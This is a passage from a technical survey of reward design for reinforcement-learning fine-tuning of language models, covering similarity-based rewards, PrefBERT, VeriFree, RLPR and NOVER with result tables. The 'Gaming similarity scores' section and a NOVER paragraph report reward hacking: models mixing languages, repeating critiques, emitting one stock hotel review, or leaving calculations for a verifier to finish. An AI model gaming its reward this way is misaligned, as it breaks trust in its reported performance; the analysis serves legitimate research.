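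Embedding models also handle numbers poorly. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,000 financial questions, each with two answers that differed only in a number. For "Who owns over 15% of the company?", one answer gave an investor's stake as 20% and the other as 5%. Across 13 embedding models, the correct answer was closer to the question only 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

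That test is harder than comparing a rollout with a reference, because it requires recognizing that 20% is more than 15%. A rollout that copies the reference exactly always has a cosine similarity of 1, so changing a number in it lowers the reward. But when the wording also differs, the penalty for a wrong dose or date may be smaller than the ordinary variation between paraphrases. An embedding reward could then rank a fluent wrong answer above a clumsy correct one.

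### PrefBERT

A scorer trained on ratings can learn which differences matter. Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, built one called PrefBERT from ModernBERT, a network that reads text but doesn't generate it. PrefBERT has 150 million parameters. It reads the reference and the response together as one input, condenses the pair into a vector $h$, and computes a score:

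$$\hat r=\sigma(w^\top h+b)$$

Training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$, and the function $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The 19,000 training examples came from two existing collections, Prometheus-preference and MOCHA. Each example has a reference, a response and a quality rating from 1 to 5. Li and colleagues describe the ratings as human. They rescaled them to between 0 and 1 and trained PrefBERT to minimize the squared error of its predictions.

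They then ran GRPO on about 29,500 prompts from three sources. ELI5 consists of questions and answers from Reddit, Alpaca has answers by an older OpenAI model, and LongForm pairs existing documents with instructions that a language model wrote to fit them. They started from the 1.5B and 3B versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct, which could already follow instructions. They trained for one pass with GRPO, using four rollouts per prompt, and for three passes over the same references with SFT. The rewards included GRM-llama-3B, an ordinary reward model that doesn't take the reference as input.

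GPT-4 rated the responses to the test prompts on a scale of 1 to 5. The table shows the average rating and the share of responses rated 4 or 5.

| Training | 1.5B: average | 1.5B: 4 or 5 | 3B: average | 3B: 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.21 | 38.9% | 3.59 | 53.2% |
| SFT | 2.57 | 14.6% | 2.59 | 14.1% |
| GRPO, ROUGE-L | 2.62 | 8.8% | 3.37 | 40.7% |
| GRPO, BERTScore | 2.47 | 6.5% | 3.49 | 47.9% |
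| GRPO, reward model | 3.79 | 65.7% | 3.99 | 71.6% |
| GRPO, PrefBERT | 3.74 | 65.4% | 3.98 | 70.7% |

By this measure, PrefBERT performs as well as a reward model with 20 times as many parameters. Training with ROUGE-L or BERTScore as the reward made both models worse than before training. BERTScore had improved a base model in the BLEUBERI experiments, but the two models here already wrote better answers than many of the references.

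BERTScore was also a weak signal in *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), where a model reconstructs a text from another model's internal representation of it. DPO on pairs chosen by BERTScore hardly changed BERTScore and slightly lowered reconstruction accuracy. DPO on pairs chosen by an LLM judge improved accuracy considerably, even though BERTScore fell.

SFT's poor result has a similar cause. SFT lowered the 3B model's rating from 3.90 to 2.19 on ELI5, where the references are casual Reddit posts, but only from 3.75 to 3.32 on Alpaca. Li and colleagues partly blame the noisy references and say that SFT remains valuable when references are good. SFT also used a learning rate ten times as high and three times as many passes over the data, which gave the model more opportunity to learn the references' flaws.

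The BLEU experiments left open whether poor references harm GRPO less than SFT. With BERTScore and ROUGE-L as rewards, the answer depends on the model. The 3B model lost 0.10 points under GRPO with BERTScore and 0.22 with ROUGE-L, compared with 1.00 under SFT. The 1.5B model did about as badly with either reward as with SFT.

Four of the researchers also rated responses to 150 test prompts without knowing which model wrote them:

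| 3B model | Average rating | Rated 4 or 5 | Words per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3.21 | 37.8% | 194 |
| SFT | 1.93 | 13.4% | 146 |
| GRPO, ROUGE-L | 3.31 | 41.7% | 182 |
| GRPO, BERTScore | 3.23 | 41.5% | 180 |
| GRPO, reward model | 2.55 | 31.7% | 710 |
| GRPO, PrefBERT | 3.36 | 51.0% | 258 |

The human readers disliked the very long answers that the reward model had encouraged, but GPT-4 rated them highly. PrefBERT's lead over the untrained model is harder to measure because PrefBERT's overall average (3.36) is lower than its average on each of the three datasets (3.55, 3.60 and 3.50), which is impossible if all four figures cover the same ratings. If the dataset averages are right, the lead is larger than the overall average implies.

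### How much PrefBERT depends on the reference

PrefBERT's input includes the reference but not the prompt, so only the reference indicates what the response should be about. In that respect, PrefBERT is a reference-based metric. But it learned to score from ratings, and it can give higher scores for qualities that the references lack.

The trained models suggest that it does. The 3B model used Markdown in 81% of its responses after PrefBERT training and in 16% after SFT, which imitates the references directly. The PrefBERT-trained model also received far higher ratings than the SFT model. Moving closer to the references could hardly have produced either difference. PrefBERT therefore seems to work largely as a small reward model that uses the reference as a guide to content. Scoring responses against references for unrelated prompts would show how much its scores depend on the reference.

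This weakens the comparison with SFT, because the 19,000 ratings contain information that was not used in SFT. As with RLVRR, SFT on the model's own highest-scoring responses would be a better baseline.

### Teaching a model Tibetan

The Tibetan experiments by Zhang and colleagues offer a closer comparison, because their reward used no quality ratings. They adapted an embedding model on pairs of Chinese and Tibetan sentences, training it to place translations close together and unrelated sentences further apart. The reward for a cosine similarity $s$ was

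$$R_{\text{sim}}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } s\le\tau\\[2pt] \dfrac{s-\tau}{1-\tau} & \text{if } s>\tau\end{cases}$$

where the threshold $\tau$ is roughly the similarity that the model reached before reinforcement learning. With a threshold of 0.6, for example, a similarity of 0.8 would earn 0.5. The threshold makes all poor rollouts equal, so GRPO doesn't reinforce one bad translation for being slightly less bad than another. A second reward of 0 or 1 checked that the output did not mix languages. The total gave similarity a weight of 1.5 and the language check a weight of 1.

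GRPO can only reinforce what a model already produces, so Zhang and colleagues first taught the model some Tibetan with two passes of SFT on 5,000 examples. They then ran one pass of GRPO on the remaining data, about 90,000 examples for translation and 15,000 for headlines. They trained the comparison model with three passes of SFT on all the data. They used GPT-5.2 to compare the outputs, and a Chinese reading test called CMRC to measure how much of an existing skill each model had kept.

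| | Initial SFT | GRPO | Full SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Translation** | | | |
| BLEU | 0.395 | 0.452 | 0.601 |
| Embedding similarity | 0.559 | 0.716 | 0.828 |
| Preferred by the judge | – | 33.5% | 59.2% |
| Chinese reading | – | 47.0 | 41.8 |
| **Headlines** | | | |
| ROUGE-L | 0.220 | 0.253 | 0.310 |
| Embedding similarity | 0.577 | 0.640 | 0.650 |
| Preferred by the judge | – | 51.2% | 35.1% |
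| Chinese reading | – | 45.1 | 44.2 |

In translation, full SFT scored higher than GRPO even on embedding similarity, which GRPO was trained to increase. Kiegeland and Kreutzer had found the same with BLEU. When a task has fairly fixed answers and plenty of references, imitating the references can raise a similarity score faster than using the score as a reward.

Headlines allow more freedom, and there the judge preferred GRPO by 16 points even though its outputs were less similar to the references. This is some of the better evidence for reinforcement learning, because the SFT model was trained on the same references. However, no human readers checked the result, and the judge was assessing text in a language that language models often handle poorly.

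GRPO and SFT clearly produced different models, and GRPO forgot less, but the claim of "near-zero forgetting" goes too far. The comparison omits the original model's CMRC score, so the 47.0 could itself be a decline. On Chinese passages from the same test, the average loss per token rose from 2.61 in the original model to 2.85 after GRPO and 3.25 after SFT. Chinese was the only other language tested.

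The GRPO model also learned less Tibetan, which may explain part of the difference. SFT used a learning rate 40 times as high as GRPO's and made three passes over the data. An SFT run with a lower learning rate, stopped when its translations were as good as GRPO's, might have kept as much Chinese.

A transfer experiment partly addresses this. Zhang and colleagues trained each of the two translation models on 1,000 headlines. Although its translations had been worse, the model first trained with GRPO reached an embedding similarity of 0.569, compared with 0.546 for the one first trained with SFT. Their ROUGE-L scores were almost equal, at 0.192 and 0.194. The advantage is small and appears only on the type of measure that GRPO had been used to improve.

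### Rewards with several parts

Several teams combine similarity scores, hoping that one will catch what another misses. In *EAPO*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) used a weighted sum of four rewards to train Qwen3-8B to answer medical questions in Chinese. The first reward checks the format, and the second is ROUGE-L. The third comes from a reranker, a network that search engines use to score how relevant a document is to a query, with the reference as the query and the response as the document. The fourth comes from an LLM judge that grades only the reasoning before the answer.

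None of their experiments removes one of these rewards, so they can't show what each contributes. They instead vary how strongly training reinforces rollouts above the group's average and suppresses those below it. On a set of Chinese medical dialogues, the scores moved in opposite directions:

| Training | ROUGE-L | Reranker | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only above-average rollouts | 0.147 | 0.688 | 0.783 |
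| Both | 0.186 | 0.783 | 0.649 |
| Only below-average rollouts | 0.194 | 0.792 | 0.544 |

ROUGE-L and the reranker give similar results, while the judge's results differ. The reranker may therefore add little to ROUGE-L. The judge measures something different, as expected, because it grades a different part of the output. Zeng and colleagues did not include an SFT baseline.

Pappone and colleagues did exchange one part of a reward for another. They trained an 8B model to explain answers to Italian medical-school entrance questions, using references by tutors. After SFT on these explanations, GRPO combined a similarity reward with rewards for the correct answer, the format and the presence of reasoning. Three LLM judges compared the explanations, and the researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, in which a higher number means more wins:

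| Training | Elo |
|---|---|
| GRPO, embedding similarity | 1554 |
| GRPO, embedding similarity and ROUGE-L | 1542 |
| GRPO, ROUGE-L | 1507 |
| SFT, the starting point for GRPO | 1485 |
| GRPO, LLM judge | 1481 |

A lead of 70 points corresponds to winning about 60% of comparisons, so the gain over SFT is moderate. The GRPO models had also received extra training and a reward for correct answers, and the comparison did not include a longer SFT run. The gap between embeddings and ROUGE-L is easier to interpret because the other rewards were the same. In a separate comparison, all three types of reward gave about 58% correct answers, so the choice of reward affected the explanations more than the accuracy.

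Adding word overlap to an embedding reward did not help in either study that tried it. It lowered the Elo rating by 12 points in Pappone and colleagues' study, a difference that could be due to chance, and lowered embedding similarity from 0.716 to 0.618 in the Tibetan translation experiments.

### Gaming similarity scores

A model can also raise its similarity score without writing better text. In *DP-RFT*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write synthetic documents resembling a private collection without training it on the private text. The reward was each document's average cosine similarity to the whole collection rather than to one reference, and a separate check set the reward to zero if the document did not follow its prompt.

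Without that check, the synthetic abstracts' average similarity to a collection of real medical abstracts rose from 0.47 to 0.56. The real abstracts had an average similarity of only 0.54 to one another, so the synthetic ones had become more typical than the real ones. They were also less useful as training data, since a small language model trained on them correctly predicted 36.9% of the tokens in real abstracts, down from 38.3%. A stronger KL penalty did not solve the problem and made it harder for the model to learn the collection's style.

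Other models raised their scores in cruder ways. When Zhang and colleagues left out the language check, their model often mixed Tibetan and Chinese, because a multilingual embedding model can match meaning in either language. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model earned rewards for critiques that resembled human ones. When the reward measured only recall, the model wrote far too many critiques. After the researchers switched to F1, it eventually began repeating identical critiques.

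Scorers trained on ratings can fail more severely. In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained translation systems to maximize BLEURT, which, like PrefBERT, is a BERT-type network trained to predict ratings. Their English–German system learned to produce a review praising a hotel's location and staff, regardless of the source text. Two nearly identical versions of this review made up 1,075 of its 3,003 test translations. BLEURT gave the review a score of 0.87 even when the reference was "123".

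Li and colleagues report no such collapse with PrefBERT, and their human ratings suggest that one was unlikely in that short run. Training on BERTScore was also stable in the translation experiments, but it raised both BERTScore and BLEU by less than 1%. To make training on the weaker metrics safer, Yan and colleagues combined several metrics or added the ordinary SFT loss to the objective.

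## Rewarding the probability of a short reference answer

The rewards discussed so far score the text a model writes. A probability reward instead measures how likely the reference answer is, given the model's reasoning. Researchers developed these rewards mainly for exam-style questions with very short answers. On such questions, they work about as well as a trained verifier, a language model that decides whether an answer matches the reference. One of these methods has an SFT term in its gradient, but others do not.

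### How VeriFree works

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, introduced a method called VeriFree. Given a question $x$, the model writes its reasoning $z$ and stops where its answer would begin. The program then adds the reference $y^*$ and computes the reward:

$$R(z)=\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x,z)$$

This takes only one pass through the model, because it scores the reference's tokens without generating any. Where the reasoning meets the reference, the last character of the tag that opens the answer can form a different token depending on what follows it. So Zhou and colleagues cut the reasoning just before that character. Training was unstable when they cut after the whole tag.

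To see why this reward makes sense, suppose a checker gives a sampled answer $y$ a reward of 1 if it equals the reference string and 0 otherwise. The expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x,z)\,\mathbf{1}[y=y^*]\Big]=\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x,z)\big]$$

If only one string is correct, only one term of the sum is nonzero, so the program can use that string's probability directly instead of sampling an answer. The two objectives and their gradients are then equal for every setting of the parameters. This equality fails if the checker accepts more than one string. For example, if the reference is "8/5" and the checker also accepts "1.6", the checker's expected reward is the sum of both probabilities, while VeriFree counts only the probability of "8/5".

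VeriFree's reward is also less noisy. Suppose the model writes one of two chains of thought equally often, and the reference answer has probability 0.8 after one and 0.1 after the other. With the checker, 45% of rollouts earn a reward of 1, and the variance is $0.45\times0.55=0.2475$. VeriFree's reward is either 0.8 or 0.1, which has the same mean but a variance of 0.1225. The checker's extra variance of 0.125 comes from sampling an answer after the chain of thought is fixed, and it equals the average of $0.8\times0.2$ and $0.1\times0.9$.

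Zhou and colleagues prove the same result for the gradient. For given reasoning, VeriFree's gradient estimate is the average of the checker's estimate over all possible answers. By the law of total variance, replacing a random quantity with such an average cannot increase its variance. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) states this result under two conditions, that the answer string is unique and that matching is exact. A trained verifier accepts equivalent answers, so the theorem does not establish whether VeriFree or a trained verifier will train a better model.

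### The SFT term in VeriFree's gradient

An overlap reward for a given rollout is a fixed number, but VeriFree's reward changes whenever the model's parameters change. The product rule therefore gives the gradient two terms:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_z[R(z)]=\mathbb{E}_z\big[R(z)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(z\mid x)+R(z)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x,z)\big]$$

The first term is an ordinary policy gradient, which reinforces reasoning in proportion to the probability of the reference given that reasoning. The second term is the SFT gradient for the reference, with the model's own reasoning as part of the prompt, multiplied by the reward. Without reasoning, the first term would vanish and VeriFree would be SFT with each reference weighted by its current probability. For a reference of one token, this is exactly the DFT method of Wu and colleagues.

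In practice, Zhou and colleagues compare each rollout with the average of the others in its group, but only in the first term. With four invented probabilities, the weights are:

| Rollout | Probability of the reference | Weight on the reasoning | Weight on the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | −0.27 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.20 | −0.13 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| D | 0.60 | +0.40 | 0.60 |

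VeriFree is partly SFT by construction. The weights on the reference are never negative, so even A, the worst rollout, makes the reference more likely. If all four probabilities were 0.30, the reasoning would get no signal and the whole update would be SFT at 30% of its usual strength.

Earlier methods that reward the log-probability give the reference a weight of 1 regardless of the reasoning. Zhou and colleagues suspect that this teaches the model to give answers that don't follow from its reasoning. If the reasoning concludes that 7 apples remain but the reference is 6, such a method still trains the model to write 6 after that reasoning. VeriFree does so only weakly, because it weights the reference by its probability, which is low in this case.

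### VeriFree compared with a trained verifier

Zhou and colleagues trained three Qwen3 base models on about 61,000 questions from many subjects, keeping only questions whose reference answers had fewer than seven tokens. Each update used eight rollouts for each of 16 questions, and training lasted 3,000 to 4,000 updates, roughly one pass over the data. The comparison models learned from a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier, which its developers had trained on judgments by Gemini 2.0 Flash. Both test sets here are multiple-choice. MMLU-Pro covers 14 subject areas, and SuperGPQA covers 285 graduate-level disciplines.

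| Accuracy (%) | Untrained | Trained verifier | VeriFree |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MMLU-Pro** | | | |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 33.3 | 47.0 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 47.2 | 63.0 | 63.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 59.8 | 65.9 | 67.2 |
| **SuperGPQA** | | | |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 17.4 | 24.5 | 24.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 24.7 | 34.3 | 35.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 31.0 | 37.1 | 38.0 |

VeriFree matches or slightly outperforms the verifier in every row, without needing a second model in memory. On the 8B model, it also reached a given accuracy in fewer updates, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the lower variance. When they removed all mathematics questions from the training data, the model still improved on mathematics tests, so it had learned more than the answers to particular questions.

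In ablations on the 1.7B model, removing the comparison with other rollouts lowered accuracy by more than 3 points. Another experiment tested the assumption that each problem has only one correct answer string. The researchers used a stronger model to collect equivalent answers to the 12,000 problems in a mathematics training set, and confirmed with a rule-based program that they were correct. Training on the enlarged set improved the results only slightly. But mathematical answers vary mostly in notation, so this small gain is weak evidence of how much equivalent answers would help in ordinary prose.

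None of the ablations removes either term of the gradient, and Zhou and colleagues did not run SFT on the same references. Their results therefore show that a probability can replace a verifier, but not how much of the improvement came from the supervised term.

### RLPR and the mean token probability

The probability of a whole answer is a product, so a single unlikely token can ruin it. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, give the example of a three-token reference whose tokens have probabilities 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9 after one chain of thought and 0.05, 0.7 and 0.9 after another. The products are 0.0063 and 0.0315, a fivefold difference that could come from nothing more than the choice between two synonyms. The means are 0.537 and 0.550. RLPR uses the mean:

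$$r(z)=\frac{1}{|y^*|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y^*|}\pi_\theta(y^*_t\mid x,z,y^*_{<t})$$

The mean also allows longer references, which VeriFree's filter excludes. But the mean is not the probability of producing the reference, so the equality with exact-match reinforcement learning no longer holds. Yu and colleagues call the probability reward noisy and say that reducing its variance is crucial. They object that the product reacts too strongly to minor differences in wording. This does not contradict the theorem about VeriFree, which concerns the noise from sampling answers.

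RLPR then subtracts a baseline score $r'$, the mean probability of the reference when it directly follows the question without any reasoning:

$$\hat r(z)=\text{clip}\big(r(z)-r',\,0,\,1\big)$$

The clip function sets negative values to 0. Since $r'$ is the same for every rollout of a prompt, GRPO would cancel the subtraction anyway, so only the clipping changes the advantages. It gives the same reward of 0 to all reasoning that made the reference less likely, much as the threshold in the Tibetan experiments gave all poor translations the same reward.

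RLPR's last change is to filter out prompts during training if their rewards have a low standard deviation within the group. The threshold follows the recent average of that standard deviation. Filtering keeps GRPO from turning tiny differences between rewards into full-sized updates.

Yu and colleagues tested these choices on Qwen2.5-7B with two sets of science and mathematics problems:

| Version | TheoremQA | Minerva |
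|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 41.4 | 37.6 |
| Whole-answer likelihood instead of the mean | 33.5 | 34.2 |
| No filter | 52.5 | 55.1 |
| No baseline score | 52.7 | 54.1 |
| Full RLPR | 55.4 | 56.5 |

Using the mean matters far more than the other two changes. When the reward was the likelihood of the whole answer, the model ended up worse than before training.

### What RLPR trains

RLPR's gradient has the form

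$$\mathbb{E}_{z,y}\big[\hat r(z)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(z,y\mid x)\big]$$

where $y$ is the answer that the model itself sampled. Yu and colleagues treat the reward as a constant when they take the derivative, so VeriFree's supervised term does not appear. They describe that term as an auxiliary fine-tuning loss, although it follows directly from differentiating VeriFree's objective. RLPR never uses the reference's tokens as training targets.

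The formula does reinforce the sampled answer, which is odd, because the program replaced that answer before computing the reward. On average this has no effect. For given reasoning, every possible answer earns the same reward, and

$$\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x,z)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x,z)=\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x,z)=\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

RLPR therefore trains only the reasoning, apart from side effects of GRPO's limits on each update. Its gains cannot come from implicit SFT on the references, whereas VeriFree's could in part.

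Those gains are substantial. Yu and colleagues trained on about 77,000 questions from many subjects other than mathematics. This table shows average accuracy on seven benchmarks:

| Training | Gemma2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.9 | 35.6 | 40.9 |
| Rule-based checker | 25.3 | 38.5 | 52.6 |
| Trained verifier | – | – | 52.0 |
| VeriFree | – | – | 49.4 |
| RLPR | 26.0 | 42.3 | 53.6 |

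RLPR and VeriFree also differ in the form of the reward, the filter and the permitted length of answers, so RLPR's lead does not mean that the supervised term is harmful. The VeriFree result is also a reproduction by Yu and colleagues on a model that VeriFree's developers had not used.

RLPR's reward separated right from wrong answers well. Human annotators labeled responses to 50 general questions, and Yu and colleagues calculated how often each reward scored a correct response above an incorrect one. The rule-based checker did so 61% of the time and the trained verifier 69%. *Checking the Checkers* reports about 90% for RLPR's reward. Yet Qwen2.5-7B averaged only 1.0 point higher when trained with RLPR's reward than with the rule-based checker. Llama averaged 3.8 points higher.

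*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* also found that probability rewards slightly outperformed right-or-wrong rewards on mathematics problems with short answers, and that it mattered little which probability reward was used. But the models trained with probability rewards had much higher perplexity on the reference answers than SFT models did. So even VeriFree, with its supervised term, does not produce the same model as SFT.

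### NOVER's comparison with SFT

*NOVER* (2025) compares its method with SFT, which the VeriFree and RLPR experiments do not. It uses a slowly updated copy of the policy to calculate the perplexity of the reference after the model's reasoning, then ranks the rollouts in each group by that perplexity. For questions with objective answers, only the rollout with the lowest perplexity earns a reward. For open-ended tasks, the rewards are evenly spaced by rank. Like RLPR, NOVER has no supervised term.

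A further reward, for efficiency, equals the share of other rollouts in the group that have both higher perplexity and longer reasoning. Without this reward and the updates to the scoring copy, the model either wrote endless garbled reasoning or almost stopped reasoning. The perplexity formula may contribute to the endless reasoning, because it divides the average negative log-probability per token by $1+\log n$, where $n$ is the number of reasoning tokens, before exponentiating. If that average is 1, the adjusted perplexity is 1.35 after 10 tokens of reasoning and 1.20 after 100, so longer reasoning ranks higher even when the reference is no more probable.

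The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B separately on each task, using the same examples for SFT and NOVER. The prompted reasoning column shows the model's results before this training, when it was prompted to reason first.

| Accuracy (%) | Untrained | Prompted reasoning | SFT | NOVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Reasoning | 31.8 | 31.2 | 27.5 | 38.2 |
| General Thoughts | 48.5 | 57.6 | 45.2 | 61.8 |
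| WebInstruct | 20.7 | 29.2 | 33.5 | 36.6 |
| Stories for autistic children | 24.2 | 33.5 | 37.9 | 50.8 |
| Emotional understanding | 28.9 | 38.3 | 47.7 | 49.2 |
| Understanding others' beliefs | 44.2 | 51.0 | 57.1 | 67.8 |
| Book translation | 19.3 | 1.6 | 23.3 | 26.8 |
| Average | 31.1 | 34.6 | 38.9 | 47.3 |

NOVER beats SFT on every task, by 8.4 points on average. However, SFT trained the model to answer without reasoning first. On General Thoughts, prompting the model to reason before any fine-tuning gave 57.6%, compared with 45.2% for SFT, so much of NOVER's advantage there may come from reasoning before answering. Su and colleagues' comparison of SFT and reinforcement learning in mathematics had the same problem. A fairer baseline would sample several chains of thought, keep the one that makes the reference answer most likely, and run SFT on that reasoning followed by the reference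 answer.

SFT beat NOVER on one other task, FANToM, by 29.7% to 23.4%. Some FANToM questions ask what a person thinks of a conversation they never heard, and the right response is to say that the question has no answer. The untrained model hardly ever did this, so NOVER had almost nothing to reinforce, while SFT could copy the behavior from the references.

*NOVER* reports that training Qwen2.5-7B on WebInstruct with a verifier built for that dataset gave 30.0%, less than SFT. The model learned to sketch the first steps and leave the calculation to the verifier, which sometimes finished the problem and then accepted the answer. Zhou and colleagues used the verifier released by the same group but also penalized answers whose length differed from the reference's, which may have prevented this. Whether a probability reward matches a verifier therefore depends partly on how well researchers have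 protected the verifier from manipulation.

### GeneralThinker's controlled comparison

In *GeneralThinker*, Piao and Park (2026) trained a Qwen2.5 model on about 21,000 questions with either a right-or-wrong reward or the log-probability of the reference answer, keeping the data and algorithm the same. The two rewards averaged almost the same on mathematics and science, at 31.48% and 31.49%. On general knowledge, the log-probability reward scored higher, at 36.37% compared with 34.56%. Piao and Park treat all rewards as constants in the gradient, so the log-probability reward adds no SFT term either.

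Their full method, GeneralThinker, also adjusts the credit for each reasoning token, giving more to tokens that become more likely when the prompt contains the correct answer. This raised the averages to 33.97% and 37.04%, but only with limits on the adjustment. Without those limits, the general-knowledge score fell to 34.31%. Piao and Park warn that the signal may favor tokens that merely reveal the answer. They did not include an SFT baseline.

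### Correct answers in different words

A probability reward measures how likely the model is to produce one particular wording. Suppose the model reasons correctly and concludes that the result is 1.6, but the reference is "8/5". The reference may then have a low probability, because the model's reasoning leads more naturally to "1.6". *Checking the Checkers*, a review published in October 2026, concludes that these rewards give too little credit to correct paraphrases. It argues that VeriFree replaces a model verifier's tendency to accept wrong answers with exact matching's tendency to reject right ones.

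The review cites *DARL*, by Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), for the finding on paraphrases. They used DeepSeek-V3 to reword reference answers, checked 2,000 of the rewordings by hand, and found all of them valid. During training, they tracked the probability the model assigned to the original and reworded answers. Models trained with RLPR assigned lower probabilities to the rewordings than models trained with DARL, their own variant of RLPR. This shows that a model can be trained to give other wordings more probability than it does under RLPR, but it does not directly measure how much reward a correct paraphrase loses.

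DARL adds a small bonus when the model's own answer is somewhat less probable than the reference, up to a limit that grows with the reference's score. Huang and colleagues report that DARL beats RLPR by an average of 9.5 points on seven tests of logic, programming and writing, but much of that gain may not come from the bonus. On one logic test, Qwen2.5-7B scored 31.9 with RLPR, 42.4 in their own run with the bonus set to zero, and 43.9 with DARL. On a writing benchmark, RLPR and the run without the bonus both scored 67.5, and the bonus raised this to 70.9, so a modest benefit for writing is plausible.

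### Scores from different graders

*Checking the Checkers* also warns that the same method gets different scores in papers that use different graders (the programs or models that mark the test answers), citing the RLPR and DARL papers. But those two papers report identical scores for RLPR with Qwen2.5-7B on all six reasoning benchmarks they share, although they name different graders. Huang and colleagues probably copied the older results into the DARL paper. If so, DARL's reported lead of 1.3 points over RLPR on these benchmarks may partly reflect a change of grader.

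The VeriFree and RLPR papers show the problem more clearly. Both tested General Reasoner, a 7B model trained with the verifier discussed above, on MMLU-Pro. The VeriFree paper reports 58.7%, and the RLPR paper reports 55.4%. The grader could explain the gap, but the RLPR paper also used a random sample of 1,000 questions and a different sampling temperature. The gap of 3.3 points is larger than most of the differences between either method and a verifier. Only comparisons within one paper, with every model tested in the same way, can support a claim of parity.

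### Why short answers say little about essays

In the VeriFree experiments, the references had at most six tokens, while the trained models' responses on MMLU-Pro averaged roughly 800 to 1,200. SFT on such short references can teach the final answer but provides no examples of reasoning, so it leaves a great deal for reinforcement learning to add. A reference essay, by contrast, contains nearly everything the reader wants, and SFT can train the model on all of it.

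Reasoning also determines much less of the reference when the reference is an essay. Once a model has calculated that a train arrives at 4:15, the probability of the reference "4:15" can rise from almost zero to almost one. A good outline makes an essay's main points more likely, but it can hardly determine their order, the examples or the phrasing. The probability of a whole reference also shrinks toward zero as its length grows, which is why VeriFree's reward fails on long texts.

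RLPR's mean does not shrink in this way, but it may be nearly the same after good and bad reasoning. The model predicts each word of the reference after receiving all the preceding ones, which often predict it better than any plan could. The small differences in the mean could then reflect wording more than substance. This may be why RLPR beat SFT by less than a point on the open-ended benchmarks that Jiang and colleagues used.

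NOVER's result on children's stories is a partial exception, since it beat SFT by 13 points on a task with long answers. But those stories follow strict rules about structure, tone and point of view, which a model can work through before it writes. Replacing the reference stories with a written set of criteria raised accuracy from 50.8% to 64.4%. In this variant, the model wrote a story and then an assessment of it, and the reward depended on how likely the story made the criteria.

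## Log-probability rewards on long answers

VeriFree's reward fails on long references because the probability of the whole reference is almost zero. Taking the logarithm solves this, but it also gives the SFT term in the gradient its full weight. In a 2026 comparison on proofs and general instructions, models trained with this log-probability reward almost stopped reasoning, and their perplexity matched that of SFT models.

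### Why the probability of a long answer vanishes

Suppose a model gives every token of a reference a probability of 0.8. A 5-token answer then has a probability of $0.8^5$, or 0.33, and a 300-token answer $0.8^{300}$, or about $10^{-29}$. The natural logarithms are −1.1 and −66.9. Dividing by the number of tokens gives −0.22 in both cases.

A reward has to distinguish between rollouts for the same prompt. Here are four invented chains of thought for a prompt with a 300-token reference:

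| Reasoning | Log-probability of the reference | Probability of the reference | Typical probability per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −60 | $9\times10^{-27}$ | 0.819 |
| B | −62 | $1\times10^{-27}$ | 0.813 |
| C | −65 | $6\times10^{-29}$ | 0.805 |
| D | −67 | $8\times10^{-30}$ | 0.800 |

The reference is about 1,100 times as likely after A as after D, so A is clearly more useful. But VeriFree scales its updates by these probabilities, so they are far too small to change the model. GRPO would enlarge the differences by dividing by the standard deviation. The advantages would then be +1.72 for A and −0.36, −0.67 and −0.68 for B, C and D, so training would discourage B almost as if it were a failure. With log-probabilities as rewards, the advantages are +1.30, +0.56, −0.56 and −1.30. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* therefore describes log-probabilities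 as more practical for long references.

Dividing the log-probability by the length of the reference doesn't change these advantages, because all four rollouts have the same reference and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the common factor. If the training program doesn't divide by the standard deviation, prompts with long references count for more unless the log-probability is divided by length.

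### An SFT term at full weight

With a log-probability reward, the objective for a prompt $x$ is the average log-probability of the reference $y^*$ over the model's own reasoning $z$:

$$J(\theta)=\sum_z \pi_\theta(z\mid x)\,\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x,z)$$

As with VeriFree, the product rule gives two terms. Replacing $\nabla\pi$ with $\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$ in the first turns the sum back into an average over rollouts:

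$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_z\big[\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x,z)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(z\mid x)+\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x,z)\big]$$

The first term is again a policy gradient on the reasoning, and the second is the SFT gradient for the reference given that reasoning. The SFT term always has a weight of 1 here, whereas VeriFree multiplies it by the probability of the reference, which would be about $10^{-29}$ for a long answer.

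The balance between the two terms therefore depends on how much the reasoning changes the probability of the reference. If the reference is equally likely after every rollout, the policy gradient is zero and the whole update is SFT. If the model also writes no reasoning, this is ordinary SFT. An implementation can omit the SFT term by treating the reward as a constant when computing the gradient, as Piao and Park did, so two methods with the same log-probability reward may differ in whether they include SFT.

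### JEPO

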